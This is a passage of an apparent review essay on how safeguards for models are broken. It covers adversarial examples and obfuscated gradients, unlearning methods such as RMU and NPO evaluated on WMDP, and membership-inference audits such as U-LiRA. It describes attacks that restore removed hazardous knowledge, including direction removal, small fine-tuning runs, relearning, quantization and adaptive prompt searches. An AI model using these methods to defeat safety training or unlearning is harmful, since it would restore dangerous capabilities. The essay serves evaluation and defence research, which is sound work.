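# Broken Defenses Again: Unlearning, Tamper Resistance, Watermarking and Representation-Based Safeguards for Language Models

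## Adversarial examples and how their defenses were broken

A safeguard for a language model is meant to stop people from misusing the model or disguising its output. Some safeguards remove dangerous knowledge from the model, some make removed knowledge hard to restore, some mark the model's text so that software can recognise it later, and some act on the model's internal computation. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published safeguards of all these kinds as robust, and other researchers then defeated many of them with attacks designed for them. The same thing had happened earlier with image classifiers. From 2013 on, researchers proposed many defenses for these programs, and outsiders broke most of the ones they tested thoroughly.

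A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by repeating this step. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts little by little until its predictions fit a huge body of example text. When the trained model runs, it computes further numbers between input and output, called activations or internal representations, which vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes the weights again, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, but users can reach a served model only through its provider's interface. An attacker's options depend heavily on which kind of access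 they have.

### A small change to a picture

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that classifiers which do well on ordinary pictures mislabel altered copies that are "indistinguishable from the regular examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the classifier labeled the altered photograph "gibbon", a result repeated in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

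The change is calculated from the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss and how fast the loss increases. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in that direction. They explained why such a small change is enough by considering a unit that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m* and each input shifts by ε, with a sign that matches its weight, the sum moves by ε*mn*. The effect on the sum therefore grows with *n* even though no pixel moves by more than ε, and even a small photograph has a hundred thousand inputs. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out.

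### Why the strongest attacker is the measure

Accuracy on ordinary pictures is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause errors, whereas an attacker chooses inputs for that purpose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The relevant measure of a defense is therefore its accuracy under the strongest attack.

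The strongest attack has to be defined within limits, or every defense would fail trivially. A threat model sets these limits by stating what an attacker knows, what they can access or change, and what resources they have. A typical threat model for images lets the attacker know the whole network, including its weights (white-box access), and change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Within these limits, a defense doesn't count as more robust because an attacker lacked knowledge or gave up early. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defenses hold equally well, but an attack takes one second against the first and ten against the second, the second is no more robust. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defenses for language models, note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that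 computer security has long used this standard.

The standard rules out the easiest kind of test, a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defense existed. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) object to static tests with an informal theorem that, for any attack, one can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust.

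### Ten detectors, nine defenses, thirteen more

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, and researchers turned to detectors, which only try to recognise and reject such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They tested each against an attacker unaware of the detector, an attacker who knew everything about it and, where informative, an attacker who knew its design but not its trained parameters. Six of the ten were much weaker than their authors believed even against the unaware attacker, and none withstood the fully informed one.

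One of these schemes attached a detector to the classifier's internal activations, an approach also used later with language models. It caught 99% of pictures made with simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered pictures. An attack on the classifier and detector together then defeated it completely, with changes too small to see. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between original and adversarial images that appeared in the MNIST test set of handwritten digits but not in colour photographs. The difference came from the borders of the MNIST images, which are almost always blank in the originals and slightly grey in the altered copies.

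The tenth case is the most instructive, because a less persistent attacker would have given up. The detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected a picture if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why their search got stuck, changed the quantity it was minimising, and reached 98% success. The alterations had to be about five times larger on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only scheme "not completely broken".

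A year later Athalye and colleagues turned to the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and took the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on what the study named obfuscated gradients. The standard attack improves an adversarial example step by step, following the gradient. A defense can make that gradient useless without changing the fact that a misclassified picture lies close by. The attack then wanders about and fails, and the authors of the defense record the failure as robustness. The study found three ways in which this comes about:

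- The defense contains an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values into coarse steps. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that operation when computing the gradient, and leave the real one in place otherwise.
- The defense transforms the picture at random each time, so that a gradient from one run misleads on the next. Averaging over many runs recovers the direction.
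- The defense passes the picture through a long loop of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. A change of variables can take the loop out of the calculation.

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to circumvent six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, each under the threat model of its own paper. The attack on the partially circumvented defense, which redraws the input with a generative network before classifying it, succeeded 45% of the time. One group of researchers had dismissed a stronger attack on their random resizing of images as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced accuracy to zero.

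Obfuscation leaves signs that researchers can check for. An attack without access to the weights may do better than one with full access, a single large step may beat many small ones, or accuracy may stay high even when the attacker can change the image without limit. A later defense, which combined many networks using error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could move by half the full brightness range. A change of that size can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could score that well on ten classes against an effective attack. The paper proposing the defense had cited its accuracy curve as evidence against obfuscation, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the curve as a sign of obfuscation and traced the effect to a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the code.

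That defense was among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues chose from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost no papers had tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own, which is close to running a static test. The new attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

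| Defense | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values recoded in coarse steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Generative model that cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Many networks with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
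| Network that keeps only its largest activations, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The defense in the last row is a milder case. Tramèr and colleagues thought that its developers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected it to hold. The test was flawed because the developers' attack wasted effort on fooling detectors that it didn't need to fool.

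The thirteen defenses were not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues wanted one for each distinct idea. However, they reported every defense they had selected at the outset, and authors from twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with proofs, so these counts cover only defenses that rested on experiment alone. For those, it seems fair to say, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) do in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that most papers proposing a defense "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

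### What survived

Two of the nine defenses of 2018 kept the protection they had claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. One-step attacks are weak, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a strong many-step attack inside the training loop and stated the goal as one problem:

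min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x a picture, y its correct label, L the loss, S the set of alterations the threat model allows, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted alteration δ of each picture. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst alteration does little harm. Each time the weights change, the attack starts again on the new network, so the network is trained against an adaptive attacker throughout.

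Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 network, measured 47% accuracy, and could not invalidate the claim.

This protection was modest, since an attacker could still fool the hardened network more than half the time, while an ordinary network labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The protection also extends only to S, so training on small changes to every pixel gives limited help against other kinds of changes. It also depends on the attack used during training. In two rows of the table, adding adversarial training to a defense that obscured the gradient gave less protection than adversarial training alone. These figures date from 2017 to 2020, but Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that variants of known, simple attacks still regularly break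 defenses published at top conferences.

### The pattern, and what belongs to it

The broken defenses share a history of four steps, which one can check for any other safeguard:

1. The authors claim that the safeguard is robust under some threat model.
2. They support the claim with their own tests, in which the attacks are weak, fixed in advance or poorly fitted to the safeguard.
3. Someone, usually in a second-party test (a test by people other than the authors), builds an adaptive attack that stays inside the threat model.
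4. The measured protection collapses, in the clearest cases to the level of a model with no safeguard at all.

An attack outside a defense's threat model does not count as breaking it. Pixel changes larger than the threat model allows will fool an adversarially trained classifier, and anyone relying on it should know that, but its developers never claimed otherwise. A defense is also not broken when its developers made a modest claim that holds up. The second defense to survive in 2018 had a claimed accuracy of 16% under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The defense that fell from 55% to 37% is a borderline case, because its developers overstated the protection but a good part of it remained.

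Authors could abuse this rule by defining the threat model so narrowly that it excludes every realistic attacker. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask that the threat model at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send queries, and that it set no artificial cap on computation. With language models, it matters a great deal who holds the weights. Fine-tuning a downloaded copy does not refute a claim of protection made only for a served model, but it is the first thing an attacker will try if the claim covers an open-weight model.

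## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, and how it comes back

Language models are trained on so much internet text that developers can hardly filter out every dangerous passage beforehand. Unlearning instead changes a trained model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Ideally, it would be indistinguishable from a model trained without that material. Retraining from scratch without the material would achieve this, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so most unlearning methods try to approximate the result with a short round of fine-tuning.

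Some people want to use unlearning to remove a person's data, for instance after a deletion request under European privacy law. Auditors check the result by trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). Others want to remove dangerous knowledge, so that the model can't help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes data removal as the more promising use, because the records to remove are identifiable. A dangerous capability doesn't correspond to a definite set of records, since a model may piece it together from harmless knowledge it has kept. Virologists and security engineers also need much of the same knowledge as attackers do.

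Removing dangerous knowledge is still attractive because it could protect against jailbreaks. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. These jailbreaks can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Most tests of unlearning since 2024 have tried to find out whether the knowledge is really gone.

### Training in reverse

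Ordinary training of a language model lowers its loss L, which is high when the model gives little probability to the word that comes next. Each step moves the weights θ against the gradient, with a small step size η: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Gradient ascent, the most direct unlearning method, changes the minus sign to a plus for the text to be forgotten, so each step makes that text less probable.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. They found two problems with gradient ascent, which penalises the correct next word. First, most words in a book have little to do with its particular content. Where Harry introduces himself, the penalty mainly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is", which it should keep. Second, the method is slow and ineffective where the model's knowledge is strong.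 When a sentence asks for Harry's two best friends, the model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". The gradient is small where the probability is high, so lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many steps, and then "Hermione" becomes the most likely word.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore gave the model another word to predict. For each position in the books they estimated what a model that had never read them would have predicted, and trained on that:

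1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model further on the books, which made its predictions lean even more towards Harry Potter.
2. They had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, list about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Tom" for "Ron". They then ran the original model on the text with the replacements in place.
3. They combined the two sets of scores that the models gave to each possible next word: v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline). Here v_baseline comes from the original model and v_reinforced from the copy with extra reading. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the score only of words that the extra reading made more likely.
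4. They fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered books, with the highest-scoring generic word as the correct answer at each position.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. Eldan and Russinovich tested the model with 300 prompts and had GPT-4 grade how much each completion revealed about the books. The resulting "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on common benchmarks dropped by at most about three percentage points. The model now described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. They cautioned that their prompts might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and released the model so that others could try.

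Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Some of their results favored the method. The unlearned model's familiarity score stayed below the original's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although the original also scored poorly there, and jailbreak prompts raised the unlearned model's score only modestly. Unlearning also lowered familiarity more than telling the original model to pretend it didn't know Harry Potter. But when they asked trivia questions instead of requesting a continuation, the gap between the models shrank greatly on questions with two options, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions.

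Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favored the method. A completion scores high if it contains terms from the books, and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid exactly those terms. They also tested for the knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an answer from the model's activations. On easy questions, the probes worked equally well on the original and unlearned models. The unlearned model had also unintentionally lost some of its familiarity with English mythology.

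They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on excerpts from the books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text, its familiarity with the books came close to the original model's. This result is harder to interpret than the trivia results, because a model that had truly lost the books would also learn something about them from reading a tenth of the text.

### RMU and the questions that measure it

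Harry Potter was a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed hazardous knowledge directly, with a set of multiple-choice questions and an unlearning method. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%.

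The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the most dangerous knowledge, because the benchmark is public and including that knowledge itself would spread it. To check that this proxy works, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to guide anyone through building a weapon.

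Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations and leaves the model's predictions out of its loss. A language model computes in layers, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) every layer adds its contribution to a running vector called the residual stream. RMU picks an early layer and fine-tunes the model with two collections of text, a forget set of hazardous material and a retain set of ordinary material. Let h(t) be the activation of the original model at that layer for token t, and h′(t) the activation of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

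L_forget = average over forget texts x of (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖h′(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts x of (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the text, u a random unit vector that Li and colleagues hold fixed, c a number that makes it large, and α the weight of the retain part. The forget part pulls the activations on hazardous text towards this large, meaningless vector. The retain part keeps all other activations where they were. On hazardous questions, the later layers then receive input they can't process, and the model produces gibberish. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each token.

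The forget sets consisted of biology papers and programming documents, and the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also collected retain texts closer to the hazardous subjects, but unlearning worked less well with them because training on them restored some of the removed knowledge. Using Wikipedia made unlearning less precise, and RMU also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

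On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on cybersecurity from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An older method, LLMU, reduced biology accuracy to 59.5% and MMLU accuracy to 44.7%. RMU did about as well on two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, where biology accuracy fell from about 75% to between 30% and 34%.

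Li and colleagues also tested robustness. Linear probes on the unlearned models did little better than guessing. GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply, jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it still got only gibberish from the unlearned version. That experiment used only two questions, one from each field. Dang and colleagues also reported that RMU models withstand jailbreak attacks.

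The threat model of Li and colleagues covered models that a provider serves online, and explicitly excluded fine-tuning by users after RMU. The provider can apply RMU immediately before putting the model online, so users cannot fine-tune it afterwards. Li and colleagues also said that RMU does not stop people from relearning the knowledge in an open-weight model.

### Undoing RMU

Because of its training loss, RMU adds nearly the same vector to the activations whenever the subject is hazardous. In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) estimated that vector by comparing the average activations of the original and unlearned Zephyr-7B, and kept the unlearned model from writing to the residual stream in that direction. The model produced coherent text again and recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They concluded that RMU works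 partly by adding a lot of noise to the residual stream and partly by something deeper, since much of the lost score did not return.

The deeper part shrank under a stronger attack. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, computed a separate direction for every layer, and the biology score rose to 64.7%, level with the 64.4% they measured for Zephyr-7B before unlearning. This attack only changes activations while the model runs and teaches the model nothing, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

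They ran a series of attacks on RMU and on negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable variant of gradient ascent. For comparison, they included a model trained to refuse hazardous questions with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method that makes refusals more likely than answers.

| Attack by Łucki and colleagues | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
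| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer off intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

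The figures are accuracies on the WMDP biology questions. Ten examples constructed to contain no hazardous material restored about 92% of the accuracy RMU had lost, and a thousand restored all three models completely. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge rather than erasing it. NPO held up best against nearly every attack, but it had also done more damage, lowering MMLU by six points before any attack.

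Most of these results don't break RMU in the strict sense, because the attacks fall outside its threat model. A user of a served model can't remove directions from its activations, delete its weights or fine-tune it after the provider has applied RMU. The exception is the adversarial text, which changes only the input and belongs to the same family as the GCG attack that Li and colleagues had offered as evidence of robustness. Łucki and colleagues noticed that RMU's noise disrupts the standard search, much as obfuscated gradients did with image classifiers, so they redesigned the search to find text that keeps the model from recognising the subject as hazardous. They needed only six questions to find text that worked across the benchmark. The search requires access to the weights, as did the original GCG test.

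After the attack, the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly far more often, but in free conversation its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The score therefore overstates how much the attack helps someone who wants a usable protocol.

Ordinary prompting also recovers some unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) attacked RMU and LLMU without using the models' internals, and reported that simple prompt changes raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. A relative increase of that size is possible only from a very low starting point, and Łucki and colleagues describe the amount of knowledge recovered as moderate. Doshi and Stickland also found that training the models on benign data brought the hazardous capabilities back.

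### Recovered or taught anew

Relearning means recovering unlearned knowledge with far less training than learning it afresh would take. *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Model through Targeted Relearning Attack* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on small amounts of harmless, loosely related text was enough to bring back knowledge that the text didn't contain. This is worrying for providers who let customers fine-tune a model, because a check of the customers' data would find nothing wrong with it.

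Such experiments are inconclusive, however, because related text may contain hints from which the model can work out the answers. In that case, the fine-tuning would be teaching the model those answers, and the unlearning might have worked. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by using facts that are independent of each other. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on some, and test it only on the rest.

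Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 100 unrelated people and answers 90% of four-option questions about them correctly. After unlearning, it scores 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A tester then fine-tunes it on the birth years of 80 of these people and asks about the other 20, whose birth years can't be inferred from the first 80. If the unlearning erased the facts, the model will guess and get about 5 of the 20 right. If it only suppressed them, the fine-tuning may lift the suppression for all 100 people and return the score to about 18. Guessing would produce 18 or more correct answers less than once in a hundred million tries. Testing the model on the 80 people in the training data couldn't distinguish the two cases, because it has just been trained on those answers.

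Deeb and Roger applied this design to RMU and two other methods, and all three failed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) summarizes their result as recovery rates above 88%. The test covers only attackers who already have part of the removed material, but it shows that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

Unlearned knowledge can come back even when nobody is trying to recover it. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often quantize it, rounding its weights to a coarse scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can restore much of the removed knowledge. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.405 and the scale has steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.4, and the change is lost. Unlearning methods that protect a model's general abilities keep its weights close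 to their original values, which makes rounding more likely to undo the unlearning.

In 2024, Che, Casper and colleagues attacked eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to existing attacks, though to different degrees. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), they argued for such tests even when users can't access the weights, because testers can try only the prompts they know of. How easily a model could be tampered with helped predict how well it would resist prompt attacks left out of the comparison, and the predictions tended to err on the side of caution. If that holds generally, the fine-tuning results also matter for served models, because they indicate how vulnerable those models may be to prompts nobody has found yet.

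### A thin wrapper

Research on fine-tuning in general offers one explanation for why ten examples can undo unlearning that used thousands of hazardous documents. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models whose tasks followed exact rules, so that they could check which abilities each model had. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, and the ability reappeared when they deleted a few weights or trained the model a little further.

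The results on unlearning fit this account well. A wrapper should be small, and Łucki and colleagues found that the weights responsible for the lost biology score made up 0.9% of the model for RMU and 2.0% for NPO. Training that doesn't teach the lost knowledge should be enough to remove the wrapper, and training on retain-set examples was. Removing the wrapper should also restore all the knowledge it hid, which fits Deeb and Roger's finding that training on some facts recovered others.

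The failure of linear probes on RMU models doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because probes read activations and the knowledge is stored in weights. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answer becomes readable around layer 19. RMU scrambles the activations from about layer 8 on, so the later layers can't compute the answer until the noise is removed. Probes did work on the Harry Potter model, whose fine-tuning left the activations mostly intact.

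There is better evidence that the wrapper account is incomplete. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU destroys the function of some neurons that carried hazardous knowledge by turning them into sources of noise, although their attempts to confirm this were inconclusive. NPO was also slower to reverse than a thin wrapper should be, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. Still, a thousand harmless examples fully restored the NPO model's biology score, so NPO seems more likely to make a thicker wrapper than to erase much knowledge.

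*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods like NPO better resist relearning from the unwanted material, while methods like RMU better resist fine-tuning on unrelated subjects. The finding about RMU is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which ten retain-set examples restored more of the unlearned knowledge under RMU than under NPO. One possible reason is that a retain set meant to preserve general biology is closer to bioweapons than a subject like arithmetic is. The study also argues that multiple-choice scores can miss how much harmless knowledge NPO destroys along with the hazardous knowledge.

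### Copying the behaviour without the knowledge

Unlearning by fine-tuning may be easy to reverse because it leaves the old weights largely intact, so one remedy is to train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a student model from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The student sees only behaviour from which the unwanted knowledge is missing, so it has no chance to acquire what remains in the unlearned model's weights. Students resisted relearning far better than the models they were copied from, and about as well as models trained without the unwanted data.

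This is the strongest reply to the attacks so far. It also supports the wrapper account, since the fresh model picked up the unlearned model's outward behaviour but not its hidden knowledge. However, unlearning became popular because it takes hours where training takes months, and distilling into a fresh model uses up a good part of the time saved. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute, which adds random noise to the unlearned weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. The more noise they added, the more robust the result was and the longer the repair took. A developer who hasn't yet trained a model might prefer to filter the training data, but for an existing model distillation may well be the best option.

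Other researchers have kept using fine-tuning but tried to make the unlearning resist relearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) formulates this goal as the same kind of min-max problem as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with relearning as the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* works on the minor components of the model's representations, the directions in which activations vary little. It reports markedly lower accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning, with the model's usefulness preserved.

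*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures the gain on Zephyr-7B using the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy (the paper reports one minus accuracy). After unlearning with NPO, the model's accuracy is 26%. Relearning with 60 samples from the forget set raises it to 63%, the same as before unlearning. With the added defense, accuracy after the same attack is 36%. That is a large difference, but 60 samples is a small number, and anyone who downloads a model can use more.

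Attacks have improved in the meantime. *REBEL* (2026) attacks several unlearned models that look safe under standard questioning, where their accuracy is near chance. It uses an evolutionary search that keeps altering the most successful prompts, and it extracted hazardous answers without access to the models' weights. Results on multiple-choice questions call for some caution, because a long enough search will find right answers by luck. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes scoring a method by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests models over several turns of conversation. Both come closer than a single pass through WMDP to testing a model against the strongest attacker. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) adds a useful control, a model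 that never saw the books, to show how many correct references appear when there is no knowledge to recover.

The resistance reported for the new fine-tuning methods of 2026 comes from their developers' own tests, and RMU looked just as sound at that stage. Much of the evidence on both sides still comes from Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, and others of about its size, so we can infer little from it about how unlearning would work in the far larger models that companies now serve.

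## Privacy audits that overrated unlearning

When someone asks a company to delete their data, the task is narrower than removing a dangerous subject from a model. The request covers particular records, such as a photograph or a message, and the model may keep whatever it learned from other sources. An auditor therefore tests whether anyone could tell from the model that it had trained on those records, rather than trying to bring knowledge back by relearning. Ideally, the model should still match one retrained without them.

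Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The standard therefore has to compare the range of models that retraining may produce with the range that unlearning may produce. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, state it formally. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, S the records to delete and U the unlearning method. Unlearning meets the standard with parameters ε and δ if, for every set R of possible models,

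Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If both parameters are zero, the two procedures produce every possible model equally often. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier after one procedure than after the other.

Exact unlearning achieves ε = 0 by retraining. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one model. But each model then learns from less data, and if the requests are spread over all the parts, the developer has to retrain every model. The ε of approximate (or inexact) unlearning, such as a short round of fine-tuning, is generally unknown, so somebody has to measure how well it worked.

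Comparing weights doesn't help much, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Most auditors compare outputs instead, using membership inference.

### One threshold for all records

An attacker can often guess whether a record was in the training set because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on. To audit unlearning, a tester mixes deleted records with records the model never saw and asks the attacker to guess which are which. If unlearning worked as well as retraining, no attacker could do better than chance.

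Developers of unlearning methods took an attacker's failure as evidence of successful unlearning. This inference is valid only if no better attacker exists. The usual attackers were weak because they applied one rule to all records, such as a single threshold on the loss.

A single loss threshold works badly because some records are much harder to learn than others. Suppose a clear photograph of a dog has a loss of 0.10 in models that never saw it and 0.05 in models that unlearned it. For a blurred photograph, the losses are 3.0 and 2.0. With a threshold of 1.0, the attacker will always call the clear photograph "deleted" and the blurred one "never seen". An attacker who knows the usual losses for each photograph can tell the two cases apart, provided the losses don't vary too much between training runs.

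The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2022, makes a separate decision for each record. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the model under attack resembles more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted it to unlearning as U-LiRA. For a record with input x and correct answer y, it works as follows:

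1. The auditor trains many models on data that include the record, and then applies the unlearning method to remove it from each.
2. The auditor trains a second group of models without the record.
3. Each model gives some probability p to the correct answer y. The auditor rescales it to φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values look more like a normal distribution, and fits one normal distribution to each group. The unlearned group has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the group that never saw the record has μ₀ and σ₀².
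4. The auditor computes the same value for the model under audit, φ(p*), and compares how probable it is under the two distributions:

Λ = N(φ(p*); μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ(p*); μ₀, σ₀²)

Here N is the density of the normal distribution. If Λ is above 1, the auditor guesses that the model trained on the record and then unlearned it. Ordinary LiRA uses the same ratio but skips the unlearning in step 1.

A loss threshold flags only suspiciously low losses. U-LiRA also detects unlearning that overshoots, leaving a deleted record with a far higher loss than it would have under a model never trained on it.

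### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They ran each of seven unlearning methods on 40 random sets of 200 pictures per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. The methods included gradient ascent on the deleted pictures, further training on the retained ones, and retraining only the last layers. Two recent methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, did best. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on deleted pictures away from its original predictions while preserving its other predictions. SPARSITY drives many weights towards zero during further training on the retained pictures.

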